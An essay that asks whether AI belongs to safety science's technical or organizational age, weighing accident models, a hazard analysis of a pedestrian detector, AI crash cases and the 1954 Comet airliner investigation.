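# The technical, human-factors and organizational ages of safety, applied to AI

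## The three ages of safety and the question they raise about AI

Safety science studies why accidents happen and how to prevent them. Its early concerns were exploding boilers, collapsing structures and unguarded machines, and it now covers aircraft, nuclear power stations, chemical plants, hospitals and software. People in the field often divide its history into three ages. In the technical age, engineers explained accidents mainly by technology that failed or was not yet well understood. In the human-factors age, the main explanations were operators' mistakes and machines poorly suited to the people who ran them. In the organizational age, the main explanations are management, incentives, culture and regulation.

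Artificial intelligence does not obviously belong to any one of these ages. Most current AI systems learn their behaviour from data instead of having it written out in advance, which makes them look like the poorly understood machines of the technical age. But companies also build and release these systems under commercial pressure, the sort of cause that investigators in the organizational age look for.

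### Two versions of the history

James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, set out his version of the three ages in 1993. He described a technical age, in which people used engineering to deal with hazards, followed by a human error age, in which they concentrated on the operator at the scene. In the third, sociotechnical age, they attributed accidents to interactions between the technical and social sides of a system. Reason described the ages as overlapping.

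Reason (1990) had laid the groundwork three years earlier in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, which examined disasters including the gas leak at Bhopal, the Chernobyl reactor, the space shuttle Challenger and the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge. He separated active failures, which are errors at the controls with an immediate effect, from latent failures, which are decisions by designers, managers, regulators or maintenance staff that lie dormant until something triggers them. He cited an American nuclear industry body whose analysts had found 387 root causes in 180 reports of events at power plants. Operators had started only about 8% of them. Reason traced most of the causes to maintenance and to decisions by managers, though the analysts had attributed a third to deficient design, which was a concern of engineers in the technical age.

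Reason concluded that the greatest dangers no longer came mainly from a broken component or a lone operator's slip. He linked this to the success of engineers, who had added so many safety devices that many high-risk technologies were "now largely proof against single failures", while organizational dangers remained.

The safety researchers Andrew Hale and Jan Hovden published the other standard version in 1998. *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* (Waterson, Robertson and colleagues, 2015) summarises it as a history of the scientific study of safety. The age of technology runs from the nineteenth century to the Second World War, with remedies such as safety valves and machine guards. In the age of human factors, researchers combined the study of operators with existing methods of risk analysis. From the 1990s they turned to managing safety and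 to what they called safety culture. *A need for new theories, models and approaches to occupational accident prevention?* (Hovden, Albrechtsen and Herrera, 2008) retells this history and describes how the work on human factors merged with the technological approaches, so here too the earlier age continued within the later one.

In a 2014 book that Darby (2014) quotes at length in *Right Flight*, Erik Hollnagel, a professor at the University of Southern Denmark, dates the start of the technical age to the Industrial Revolution. He says technology was the dominant threat then because the machinery was "clunky and unreliable" and because people had not yet learned to analyse its risks systematically. The second reason matters for AI because it means that poor understanding of a machine is a sign of the technical age, even when nothing in the machine breaks.

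### The accidents at the turning points

Hollnagel dates the end of the technical age to 28 March 1979, when a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania went out of control. *Safety management practices have changed significantly over time*, from Australia's nuclear safety regulator, ARPANSA, gives the same account and quotes the presidential commission that investigated the accident as finding "people-related problems and not equipment problems".

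*Safety management systems from Three Mile Island to Piper Alpha* (Swuste, Groeneweg and colleagues, 2017) reports that the commission found technical failures, human error, deficient management procedures and an inadequate system for managing safety. A water pump failed, and radioactive gas escaped through an open safety valve. More than 100 alarms rang at once in a control room poorly designed for a crisis. The responsible managers were several hundred kilometres away. An investigator could have assigned Three Mile Island to any of the three ages, but the usual account assigns it to the human-factors age because the lesson people drew from it was about human factors.

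Accounts of the organizational age usually begin with two accidents in 1986, the loss of Challenger shortly after launch and the explosion at Chernobyl. ARPANSA quotes the presidential inquiry into Challenger, which described a tendency among managers to contain serious problems rather than pass them on. After Chernobyl, the International Atomic Energy Agency called for a "nuclear safety culture". Yet *Human Factors in Large-Scale Technological Systems' Accidents* (Meshkati, 1991) treats Chernobyl, together with Three Mile Island, as a case for human factors. Hollnagel adds the runway collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife to the organizational accidents. This is an awkward choice because the collision happened in 1977, two years before the accident he uses to mark the start of the human-factors age.

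Some authors add a fourth age. ARPANSA starts a "systems" or "holistic" age with the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, after which investigators paid more attention to how technology, people and organizations interact. But on a timeline in lecture slides by Hollnagel (2010), Columbia appears to mark the age of safety management, another name for the organizational age. Other fields divide the history differently. *Human Healthcare and Its Pharmacy Component from a Safety Point of View* has a fourth stage of "cognitive complexity" that begins in 2015. *Human Factors in Security Research* (2021) divides the literature on human error into five stages, and *Critical Human and Organizational Factors for Structural Safety* puts safety management systems before human and organizational factors.

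These disagreements suggest that nobody found the boundaries between the ages by measurement. The ages are a teaching device, and authors pick accidents to illustrate them. For the question about AI, the proposed systems age can be grouped with the organizational age, because in both, investigators look beyond the single part that failed.

### A history of attention or a life cycle

The claim that safety is now in its organizational age can mean two different things, which are easy to confuse.

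The three ages may be a history of what safety researchers across all industries paid attention to in a given period. *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper from about 2013 by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, says that the "focus of attention shifted" during the second half of the twentieth century from technology to human factors and then to organizations and safety culture. *Safer Systems* similarly says that people explained accidents more and more often by the human factor from the 1980s onwards. Hovden and colleagues write that "we see what we look for", and the accidents themselves may have changed much less than the explanations for them.

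Or the three ages may describe a life cycle that each new technology goes through separately. A new kind of machine first fails in ways its designers could not foresee. Engineers learn from the failures and make the machine reliable. The remaining accidents then trace back to operators, and later to the organizations that employ them.

The claim that AI is still in the technical age assumes that the ages are a life cycle that each technology goes through from the beginning. Without that assumption, nuclear power and AI could not be in different ages at the same time. If the ages are instead a history of how attention in safety shifted, a technology of 2026 belongs to the organizational age because of when it arrived, and its investigators can use existing organizational explanations from the first accident.

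The founding texts give the life cycle little direct support. According to summaries by Waterson and colleagues and by Hovden and colleagues, Hale and Hovden traced how a field of research developed, and neither summary mentions a claim that every technology repeats the sequence. Reason comes closer, because his argument about managers applies to complex systems with elaborate defences. It doesn't cover technologies without such defences, which may well still fail for technical reasons. But he also thought that simpler systems, with fewer defences, need fewer latent failures to produce an accident, so bad management could cause accidents early in a technology's life as well as late.

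Later writing is only partly helpful. In *From protection to resilience*, Hollnagel (2008) quotes Hale and two colleagues, who wrote in 2007 that designers cannot reasonably predict some consequences of technology, "particularly in new technologies, using new materials and scientific principles". The Comet, an early jet airliner that broke up in flight in the 1950s, fits this description. But the passage is about what designers can foresee and what they owe the public after learning from an accident, and it does not describe a sequence of ages.

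According to *The relevance of U.S. Strategic Highway Safety Plans in a future context*, managers in hazardous industries spent some twenty years moving towards systems theory while road safety stayed with older models of driver, vehicle and road. Two fields can therefore be at different stages at the same time, but the order doesn't fit a life cycle. Cars are decades older than nuclear reactors, so if technologies moved through the ages as they matured, road safety should have reached systems theory first. A series of catastrophes in the 1980s seems to have prompted the change in the hazardous industries, which looks more like a shift of attention that reached some fields before others.

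So the life cycle is probably a later extension of the ages, and anyone who places AI in the technical age has to defend that with evidence about AI. The best place to start is an assumption Hollnagel makes about machines. In the book that Darby reviews, Hollnagel writes that engineers can make even very complicated technical systems work by ensuring that "every component functions according to specifications". For him, people and organizations are the difficult part. In 2008 he had argued, with large organizations in mind, that nobody can fully specify a system that is only partly understood and that changes while someone is still describing it. Machines, by contrast, perform at an almost constant level until they break. If a learned model is a machine that nobody can fully specify, the difficulty is now in the technology itself.

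### A pedestrian detector

A component is a part of a system that engineers can describe and test separately. For example, a car may have a detector, which is software that marks pedestrians in the pictures from a camera behind the windscreen so that the car can brake in time. The detector is one component, and the pump that builds up pressure in the brakes is another. The detector is also a trained component, because its behaviour comes from data and no programmer wrote it. Engineers collected many pictures in which people had marked the pedestrians by hand, and an automatic procedure adjusted the numbers inside the detector until its marks closely matched theirs.

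A specification is a statement of what a component must do, exact enough to check any behaviour against it. The pump's specification could be to reach a stated pressure within, say, 150 milliseconds of the signal, which anyone can check with a gauge and a clock. For the detector, an engineer might write "mark every pedestrian within 50 metres", but the detector receives only the brightness and colour of points in an image, and nobody has a rule for which arrangements of points are pedestrians. Such a rule would have to cover a child dressed as a cardboard robot, a life-size figure printed on the side of a bus, and a man behind a van with only one shoe showing. People can mostly judge such cases when they see the picture, but they cannot write down the answer for every picture in advance.

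Verification means checking that a component meets its specification. Engineers can verify the pump. For the detector, they can count how often its marks agree with human marks on the pictures they have collected. This may be very good evidence of how it will do on similar pictures, but it is less clear how much they can learn from it about a street unlike any in the collection.

Validation means checking that the specified system is the one needed in use. Suppose the detector marked every pedestrian within 50 metres, as specified. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a steady rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 100 kilometres an hour (27.8 metres a second), braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 55 metres, not counting any delay in the software or the brakes. The detector would therefore be inadequate for a fast road even if it met its specification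 perfectly. Validation can fail in this way even with conventional components, so a car can be dangerous for technical reasons other than a missing specification.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Here the hazard is a car moving towards a person whom the detector has not marked. It exists even if the person steps back onto the pavement and nobody is hurt. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common accuracy score for models, also distinguishes hazards from losses, and treats many habits of AI developers as hazards in their own right.

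Now suppose that the car hits a man in a dark coat at night. An engineer of the technical age would examine the detector, which missed him. A human-factors specialist would look at the driver, who had stopped watching the road after months of uneventful trips. An organizational investigator would ask why the company sold the car when so few of its pictures were taken at night, and who had approved the sale. All three explanations can be true of one crash, but the three specialists would disagree about which matters most across many crashes and which remedy would prevent the most of them.

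### The question

Is AI still in the technical age, because trained components have no specification to verify them against, or do organizational explanations already fit AI accidents best? If AI is in the technical age, effort should go first to finding ways to specify, test and understand trained models, and to keeping them out of places where unexpected behavior could kill someone until such methods exist. Better management would achieve less than its advocates hope, since even a careful and well-funded company could not know what its model would do next. If organizational explanations fit best, effort should go to release decisions, staffing, incident reporting, audits and regulation, and waiting for a science of trained models would leave known causes of accidents in place.

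Several writers on AI already lean towards the organizational answer. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that design choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe, and that hazard analysis must include the setting where people use the system and the institutions around it. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, makes a similar criticism of the whole field. One can accept all of this and still think that most of the surprises come from the model. Technical work isn't secondary just because it isn't enough, and the argument from missing specifications concerns how much of the danger technical work leaves untouched.

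Several kinds of evidence can help answer the question. Theories of accidents make different assumptions about components, and some may not apply to components that nobody can specify. The history of earlier technologies, such as the Comet, can show whether better-run organizations could have prevented accidents that looked purely technical at the time. Engineering standards set out what regulators and certifiers ask of ordinary software, and so what a trained model would have to match. Experiments can test whether people can specify trained models and predict their behavior at all. Investigations of single accidents give the most detail about causes, while counts of causes across many accidents cover more cases in less detail. Finally, accident rates can test the life cycle, which implies that a new technology's accident rate should fall with experience while engineers are still learning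 how it fails.

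## What accident theories assume about components

An accident model is a general theory of how accidents happen, and it guides what investigators look for. The best-known models all make assumptions about components, usually without stating them. For example, they may assume that a part is either sound or broken, or that someone once wrote down what it should do. These assumptions cause few problems for boilers and brake pumps. If they are false for trained components, a theory that attributes chemical plant accidents to management may not apply to AI.

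### Dominoes and layers

In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, described an accident at work as a row of five falling dominoes. A worker's ancestry and upbringing produce a personal fault such as recklessness, and the fault produces an unsafe act or condition, which leads to the accident and then the injury. Removing any domino stops the sequence, and Heinrich thought the unsafe act or condition was the best one to remove. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) treats this as a special case of the chain-of-events model that most engineers use. In Leveson's example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, and the tank bursts and throws out fragments. Engineers can break the chain by coating the tank or putting a screen around it.

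Chains of this kind don't belong to any one age of safety. In 1976 Bird and Loftus made a lack of control by management the first step in the chain, but they didn't change how the chain works. Each part must have a sound state and a faulty one, and somebody must be able to tell them apart before the accident. A missing guard is visible, for example, and corrosion is measurable. Software fits badly, as Leveson points out, because a program "does exactly what it was told to do", so the chain can include an engineer's earlier mistake but no failure of the program itself. The pedestrian detector fits even worse, because nobody told it to ignore the man in the dark coat, and on the night it misses him it is in the same condition as on every night before.

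Reason's model, from the 1990 paper that separated latent from active failures, has five layers one behind another: senior decision makers, line managers, the preconditions for work (reliable equipment, a trained workforce), the work itself, and the defences that catch mistakes. A cost-saving decision at the top might leave a department short of staff. The remaining workers are under time pressure, one of them skips a step, and the safety device that should have caught the omission happens to be off. In later drawings, the layers are slices of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up.

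Reason wrote that each cause of an accident was necessary and none was sufficient, and he named designers among the people whose decisions create latent failures. His text therefore doesn't support Leveson, who has a rival model and dismisses his as the old chain of events redrawn, in which each event is enough to cause the next and design errors don't seem to appear.

When he wrote that "the greatest dangers stem not so much from the breakdown of a major component" as from failings in management, he was assuming that engineers had already dealt with single failures. A car that relies on one detector and one bored driver to notice pedestrians doesn't meet that assumption. Adding a backup helps only if it fails on different occasions from the original, and a second detector trained on the same pictures could easily miss the same pedestrian.

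A blind spot in a detector resembles a latent failure because it lies dormant until the detector meets a pedestrian it can't detect. But Reason thought that people with enough access and knowledge could find latent failures in advance, while nobody could foresee all the local events that trigger them. A detector's blind spot is about as hard to foresee as those events.

### Normal accidents and reliable organizations

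The American sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, after the Three Mile Island accident. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarizes his theory and applies it to AI. The theory depends on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways the operators don't expect and can't follow. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads to the next, with little slack to stop it. In a system with both, small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident that the operators don't understand in time. Reorganizing won't help much, because central control tightens the coupling and local control adds complexity.

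Perrow distinguished these accidents from ordinary component failures. The operators may understand every valve but not how the valves behave together. With a trained component, they may not understand even the single part. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an early case from the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers introduced controllers that adjusted their own settings from incoming data. While a plant ran smoothly, the data varied too little to determine the settings, which drifted until the controller suddenly began to oscillate. The oscillation produced more varied data, the settings recovered, and the oscillation stopped. No part had broken, and the designers had no way to predict the behaviour because it appeared only when the controller was running the real plant.

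Other researchers doubted that such accidents were unavoidable. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators studied nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the power grid, where organizations ran dangerous technology for long periods without a major accident. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, lists five habits of these high-reliability organizations. Their staff:

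- assume that there are kinds of failure they have not yet seen, and study every near miss;
- distrust simple explanations and bring in people with different expertise;
- keep a small group constantly aware of what the system is doing;
- practise improvising;
- let anyone raise an alarm and stop work.

The two theories may describe different periods in one organization's life. Williams and Yampolskiy report an argument by Shrivastava and colleagues that a good record makes people in a careful organization complacent, so the organization drifts from its written procedures and then becomes prone to the kind of accidents Perrow described.

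An organization that expects surprises seems like the right one to use a component nobody can specify. Dietterich, a computer scientist, comes close to that conclusion, and adds that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it cannot reach high reliability. His example is police in South Wales, who used face recognition at 15 public events. They caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alarms were wrong. He thinks a police force could manage this by having people check every alarm, but an officer with a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, could not.

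The example deals with the detector's alarms but not its misses. People can check an alarm, but nothing prompts them to check a miss, and misses kill pedestrians. Dietterich's remedy also includes a technical condition, that the behavior of AI systems "can be predicted by the human members of the team". The crews of aircraft carriers and power stations mostly had predictable equipment already. If a trained component can't meet the condition, good organization can do less to prevent accidents than the studies of those crews suggest.

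### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson's own model, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), is a systemic accident model, meaning that it places causes in the interactions and control of a whole system of people, organizations and machines. Its basic unit is a control loop, in which a controller (a person or a computer) sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller uses the feedback to form a picture of the process's state, called a process model, and chooses its next command based on that picture. Control loops are arranged in levels. For example, software controls the brakes, a driver supervises the software, a company decides what software the driver gets, and a regulator oversees the company. Safety means enforcing constraints on how the whole system behaves, and accidents happen when control is inadequate.

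*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which was lost even though its sensors, software and engines all worked as intended. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs, the sensors in them produced false signals of a landing, so the software shut down the engines while the lander was still 40 metres above the surface. Engineers had expected the false signals, but the software's requirements didn't mention them.

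STAMP does not depend on parts breaking, so it looks well suited to AI. But in the handbook's examples, somebody could have written the right requirement and did not. Dobbe, who builds his chapter on AI around Leveson's lessons, quotes her view that nearly all serious accidents involving software over twenty years came from flawed requirements and hardly any from coding errors. She says the worst problems arise when "nobody understands what the software should do or even what it should not do". She was writing about conventional programs, but something close to this lack of understanding is normal for a trained component.

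### The technical-age argument in four premises

The argument that AI is still in the technical age has four premises, though nobody in this literature sets it out as a formal proof.

1. Engineers can verify a component only against a specification.
2. Trained components that perceive the world have no specification, and nobody knows how to write one.
3. If a system depends on a component that nobody has verified, most of its serious accidents will come from that component behaving in ways nobody predicted.
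4. Better management could not prevent most of those accidents.

If all four hold, the main explanation for AI accidents is poorly understood technology, which is what defines the technical age.

Verification needs a specification by definition, but people trust many things that nobody has verified. No one has a specification for an airline pilot, for example, and passengers rely instead on licences, training, a second pilot and a long record of flights.

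Some trained components do have a specification. If engineers train a network to imitate a known formula for braking distance, the formula is its specification. The pedestrian detector has only a partial one, since engineers can require its marks to arrive within a tenth of a second. Working through a hazard analysis shows how much of the detector's specification is missing.

### A hazard analysis of the pedestrian detector

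Leveson and colleagues built System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on STAMP to find hazards before an accident. Analysts begin with a loss they want to prevent, here the death or injury of a person, and then name the hazard. Leveson and Thomas tell them to describe the state of the whole system without mentioning individual parts, so they should write "the car is too close to a person in its path to stop in time" rather than "the detector has not marked a pedestrian."

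Inverting the hazard gives the safety constraint that the car must begin to brake while it still has room to stop before reaching a person in its path. A car travelling at speed *v* with deceleration *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*, and a delay *t* before the brakes take effect adds *vt*. At 50 kilometres an hour (13.9 metres a second), with a delay of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 21 metres to stop.

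Next the analysts draw the control structure. The braking controller, a small conventional program, receives the detector's marks with an estimated distance for each, tracks whether anyone is in the path, and commands the brakes. The analysts then look for the four ways a command can be unsafe under the method: the controller might not brake when a person is in the path, might brake hard when the road ahead is clear and a lorry is close behind, might brake too late, or might release the brakes too soon.

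Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, gives templates for turning each of these into a requirement, of the form "Controller X shall provide CMD Y when D". In this case, the requirement is that the braking controller shall command full braking within 50 milliseconds of receiving a pedestrian mark at a distance below *vt* + *v*²/2*a*. Every term in this requirement is a number inside the computer, so an engineer can check it by feeding the program artificial marks at all speeds and distances, or by reading the code and proving that it complies.

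The controller could pass and the car could still hit the man in the dark coat. The handbook tells analysts to describe the danger by the actual state of the world, not the controller's estimate of it, and in this case a man is in the road. They therefore trace the missing command back to missing feedback and require the detector to mark every pedestrian in the car's path at 21 metres or more, within 100 milliseconds. They can measure the time with a clock, but they can't check that the detector marks every pedestrian, because nobody has a rule for which images contain one. They could instead require it to mark 99.9% of the pedestrians in a collection of 100,000 pictures. They could check that requirement, but it would cover only those pictures, while the safety constraint applies to the street.

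Conventional software has a version of the same gap. An airliner must not engage its thrust reversers in the air, but no sensor directly detects that it has landed, so engineers used clues such as weight on the wheels and how fast they were spinning. In one accident in the handbook, the wheels slid over water on the runway, the reversers would not engage, and the aircraft ran off the end. The engineers' stand-in for "landed" was wrong, but they had chosen it and could write it down. A colleague could therefore have asked about wet runways before the first flight, and after the accident everyone could see which clue had failed. The detector's stand-in for "pedestrian" consists of a great many numbers that nobody chose. After a crash, its makers can add thousands of pictures of dark coats to the training data, which will probably raise its score on dark coats but still won't give them a rule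 that a colleague could question.

Published analyses have the same problem. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned parts. All of them treated a component as the smallest unit, which Qi and colleagues consider sufficient for traditional components "whose specifications and implementations are well understood". Only two covered the development process as well as operation. Qi and colleagues therefore extended the method to cover training and the layers of the network, and tried it on an emergency braking system that had learned by trial and error in simulation. They found unsafe actions by developers, such as incompletely defining what the system should be rewarded for. But the analysis ends in causes like "the model's generalisation ability is inadequate" and remedies like adding more varied training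 data. These remedies are sensible advice for developers, but they give an inspector nothing to check the finished system against. Qi and colleagues concluded that the extended method is more comprehensive from their own comparison of the two analyses, without accident data.

### The systems reply

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a widely cited research agenda, takes a technical view of AI accidents. It defines them as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine learning systems, for example when designers specify the wrong objective. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared the agenda's categories with real cases and concluded that reports hardly ever attribute the accidents to a technical malfunction.

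Raji and Dobbe's main cases are the Tesla that drove into a lorry in Florida in 2016 and the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. They argue that the public was in effect testing both products, so everyone should have expected the software to fail. They think we need to explain why so little prevented these failures from causing deaths, whereas journalists wrote about what the software had failed to recognise. Tesla's system let a driver stop paying attention for long periods, and Uber's managers could review how their test drivers behaved but rarely did.

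Dobbe argues more generally that a hazard is a state of a system, so it makes no sense to call a model safe or unsafe by itself. Following Leveson, he holds that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety", because reliable parts can interact badly, as in the Mars lander, and other parts can prevent an unreliable one from causing harm. He accepts that building constraints into a learned model is notoriously hard, so he wants them outside it, in fail-safe mechanisms, operating rules, audits and regulation. Tesla, for example, could either make its vision system recognise crossing lorries or restrict the system to places where its mistakes were harmless. On this view, the missing specification is another known weakness of a part, and engineers have always had to design around such weaknesses.

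In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Dobbe discusses, officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The authorities had used a system that classified people by risk, but even a perfect specification for that classifier would not have given the families a fair hearing or a way to appeal. Cases like this count against the premise that most serious accidents come from a component's unpredicted behaviour.

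The evidence from the two crashes is weaker. Raji and Dobbe chose the cases to illustrate categories in a short workshop paper, so the cases can't show what is typical. They also report that American investigators named Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause, but Dobbe writes in a later chapter that the investigators named the test driver's conduct as the probable cause and the company's failings as contributing factors. "Expected to fail" also covers two different situations. In Tesla's case, investigators found that the system "was not designed to, and could not" identify a lorry crossing its path, and management decided to sell the car without guarding against that known limit. Another company might know only that its detector will miss someone, somewhere, which gives it much less to plan with.

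In another of their cases, a cancer centre in Texas spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to advise on treatment. It drew on guidelines and journal articles because privacy law prevented it from using patient records. When regulators approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of them with lung cancer, doctors revised the guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The project closed before any doctor used the tool with a real patient, so the organization did contain the weak component. Better management might have stopped the spending sooner, but it could not have made the system learn from four patients.

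### Specified parts and enforceable constraints

STAMP does not require every component to have a specification. Leveson and Thomas analyse flight crews, which have no specification, using the same four kinds of unsafe command that they use for computers. The method does require that something in the system can enforce the safety constraint.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies STPA to software with learned parts and relies on controllers outside the model, including redundant sensors, checks on inputs and outputs, and human oversight. For the car, a radar unit with a few lines of ordinary code could trigger a stop for any solid object within 21 metres, whether or not the detector had marked it. An engineer can specify and test that rule because it doesn't require a definition of "pedestrian". The car would also brake for bins and parked bicycles. The company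 could also limit the car to walking pace, or to roads without pedestrians.

These strategies all move the need for a specification to another part of the system. The radar rule works because someone can say exactly what it must do. If only a second trained component can tell a person from a bin, the engineers have stated the constraint but can't show that anything enforces it. A human driver can tell the difference, but only if she is watching, and the Tesla crash is evidence that drivers stop watching. One of Dobbe's own conditions for control is that the controller can find out what state the system is in, but a detector that misses a man sends no signal that it has missed him. Dobbe concedes that it would be "naive" to expect these strategies to transfer straightforwardly to AI, and suggests that they may be most useful for deciding when not to use AI at all.

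The premise about management is therefore too strong. Managers can refuse to release a component they can't contain, slow it down, or pay for the radar. The premise holds only where no simpler part can detect the danger and the people in charge had no good reason to expect it. John Downer, who studies the sociology of engineering, calls an accident that follows from a reasonable but false engineering belief an epistemic accident. The technical-age argument holds only if such accidents are common in AI.

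No accident model can show how common different causes are. Leveson and Thomas consider it a strength of STAMP that it includes every cause found in older models, but a model that can include any cause cannot show which ones predominate. An analyst can describe any crash as inadequate control, just as Heinrich could describe any injury as a row of falling dominoes. If a company's detector misses a man in a dark coat, an investigator using STAMP will examine the training images, the driver, the release decision and the regulator. Whether the company could have known about the problem with dark coats before it sold the car depends on what tests existed at the time and what they would have shown.

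## The Comet crashes as a comparison for machine learning

The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner to carry passengers. In January and April 1954, two Comets crashed in the Mediterranean, killing all 56 people on board. A court looked closely at which tests de Havilland had run and what it could have learned from them. De Havilland had tested the cabin harder than any rule required, so the Comet looks like a precedent for a company whose detector passes its tests and then misses a man in a dark coat.

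Lord Cohen, a judge, led the inquiry with the help of three expert assessors. Their findings are in the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955).

### The cabin and its tests

The Comet had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, to carry a useful load over a useful distance at jet speeds. Passengers cannot breathe properly in air that thin, so the cabin was kept at a higher pressure than the air outside. The difference in normal flight, which the engineers called P, was about 8.25 pounds per square inch. That was roughly 50% more than in other airliners, and the structure also had to be as light as possible.

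British rules required such a cabin to show no permanent deformation at 1⅓P and not to break below 2P. De Havilland designed for 2.5P and tested to 2P. Its engineers built two cabin sections for the tests and pressurised the front one about 30 times to between P and 2P, and another 2,000 times to a little over P.

They went beyond the rules partly because they feared that a window or door might blow out. They also believed a cabin that survived 2P undamaged would not fail in service from metal fatigue. The Air Registration Board, which set the airworthiness rules for British airliners, and other experts shared this belief.

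Metal fatigue is the weakening of metal by a load that comes and goes. A part that can carry a steady load may break after a few thousand applications of a smaller one, because a tiny crack forms and grows a little each time. Stress is the force on each square inch of metal. The closer it comes to the level that would break the part at once, the fewer applications the part survives. The experts therefore had a reason for their belief. If a cabin survives 2P, the stress at P should be at most half the breaking stress, which sounds low enough for a long life.

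Stress in a pressurized cabin's skin is uneven. In a plain cylinder under pressure, the stress around the circumference is *pr*/*t*, where *p* is the pressure, *r* the radius and *t* the thickness of the skin. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) gives a diameter of 10 feet 3 inches for the Comet's cabin and a thickness of 0.036 inches for the skin around the windows. At the working pressure of 8.25 pounds per square inch, the stress in a plain cylinder of that size would be 8.25 × 61.5 / 0.036, or about 14,000 pounds per square inch. The Comet's alloy broke at about 65,000.

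A window is a hole in the aircraft's skin, so the metal beside it has to carry the tension that the missing metal would have carried. The tension is concentrated at the corners, which engineers call a stress concentration, and a rivet hole near a corner raises it further. De Havilland estimated a stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch near the window corners, but this was an average over two or three inches of skin. Its engineers didn't try to calculate the peak because they trusted tests more than their available methods of calculation.

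The Comet began carrying passengers in May 1952. Engineers already knew that fatigue could break an aircraft's wings, but they started to worry about cabins only around the middle of that year. In June 1953 the Air Registration Board proposed a new test in which manufacturers would pressurize a cabin 15,000 times to somewhat more than its normal working pressure. The extra pressure allowed for differences between cabins built to the same drawings.

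In response, De Havilland took the front test section, which it had already pressurised to 2P, and applied roughly the working pressure about 16,000 more times, until the skin cracked at the corner of a window. At the time, no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurised flights, and the company was aiming for a life of 10,000, so its engineers concluded that the cabin was safe by a wide margin.

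### Elba and Naples

On 10 January 1954 a Comet left Rome for London. About twenty minutes later, as it climbed towards 27,000 feet, a radio message from the crew stopped in mid-sentence, and the aircraft fell into the sea off Elba with 35 people on board.

The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet services at once. A committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the Board listed possible causes, including violent vibration of the control surfaces, gusts, faulty controls, engine fire and fatigue. The committee was thinking of fatigue in the wing, because a prototype's wing had recently cracked in a test and gusts load a wing far more often than flights load a cabin. De Havilland's designers still thought their repeated pressure tests had removed any doubt about the cabin. The committee decided that fire was the most likely cause, and engineers modified the aircraft to guard against every danger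 the committee had thought of.

The minister responsible for aviation then asked his Air Safety Board whether the Comets should fly again. The board replied on 5 March that nobody had found a cause that satisfactorily accounted for the disaster, but it recommended a return to service because "everything humanly possible" had been done. Flights resumed on 23 March.

Sixteen days later, on 8 April, a second Comet crashed near Naples towards the end of its climb from Rome, killing 21 people. Engineers had pressurized this aircraft's cabin to 1⅓P in February, and it had held. This time the government withdrew the certificate of airworthiness from every Comet.

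### The aircraft in the tank

The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory at Farnborough, took over the investigation. Its engineers put a complete Comet cabin in a tank, filled both with water, and pumped more water into the cabin to imitate the pressure of a flight. They used water because a cabin full of air would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. They also bent the wings up and down to imitate gusts. The aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. After the equivalent of another 1,830, or about 3,060 in all, the cabin burst from the corner of an escape hatch window.

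The engineers then fixed strain gauges near the window corners and estimated a stress of 43,000 pounds per square inch at the edge of the skin, about two-thirds of what would break the alloy in a single loading. An Italian fishing boat brought up the piece of the Elba aircraft's roof where the cabin had first split, and it had signs of fatigue at a bolt hole. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft 900.

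This did not explain how de Havilland's own test section had lasted about 16,000 cycles. If the stress at the window corners was 43,000 at P, it should have been 86,000 at 2P, and the section should have broken the first time it reached that pressure.

The test section survived because the alloy can stretch. As the pressure approached 2P, the metal at the corners stretched permanently by an amount too small to see. The rest of the skin remained elastic and shrank back when the pressure fell, which compressed the stretched patches. When the engineers next applied P, this compression cancelled part of the pull, so the corners were under much less stress than those of a new aircraft at the same pressure. Engineers call this kind of permanent stretching cold-working, and some had already used it deliberately to make parts last longer. The test meant to prove the cabin's strength had improved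 de Havilland's specimen, and no aircraft in service had received the same treatment.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* treats cold-working as the main reason for the misleading result. Cohen more cautiously called it at least a partial explanation. The test section was also incomplete. It needed a stiff bulkhead to close its open end, it had fewer windows than the real cabin, and the windows that mattered were close to the bulkhead. Cohen's assessors could not say whether these differences had made the section stronger or weaker.

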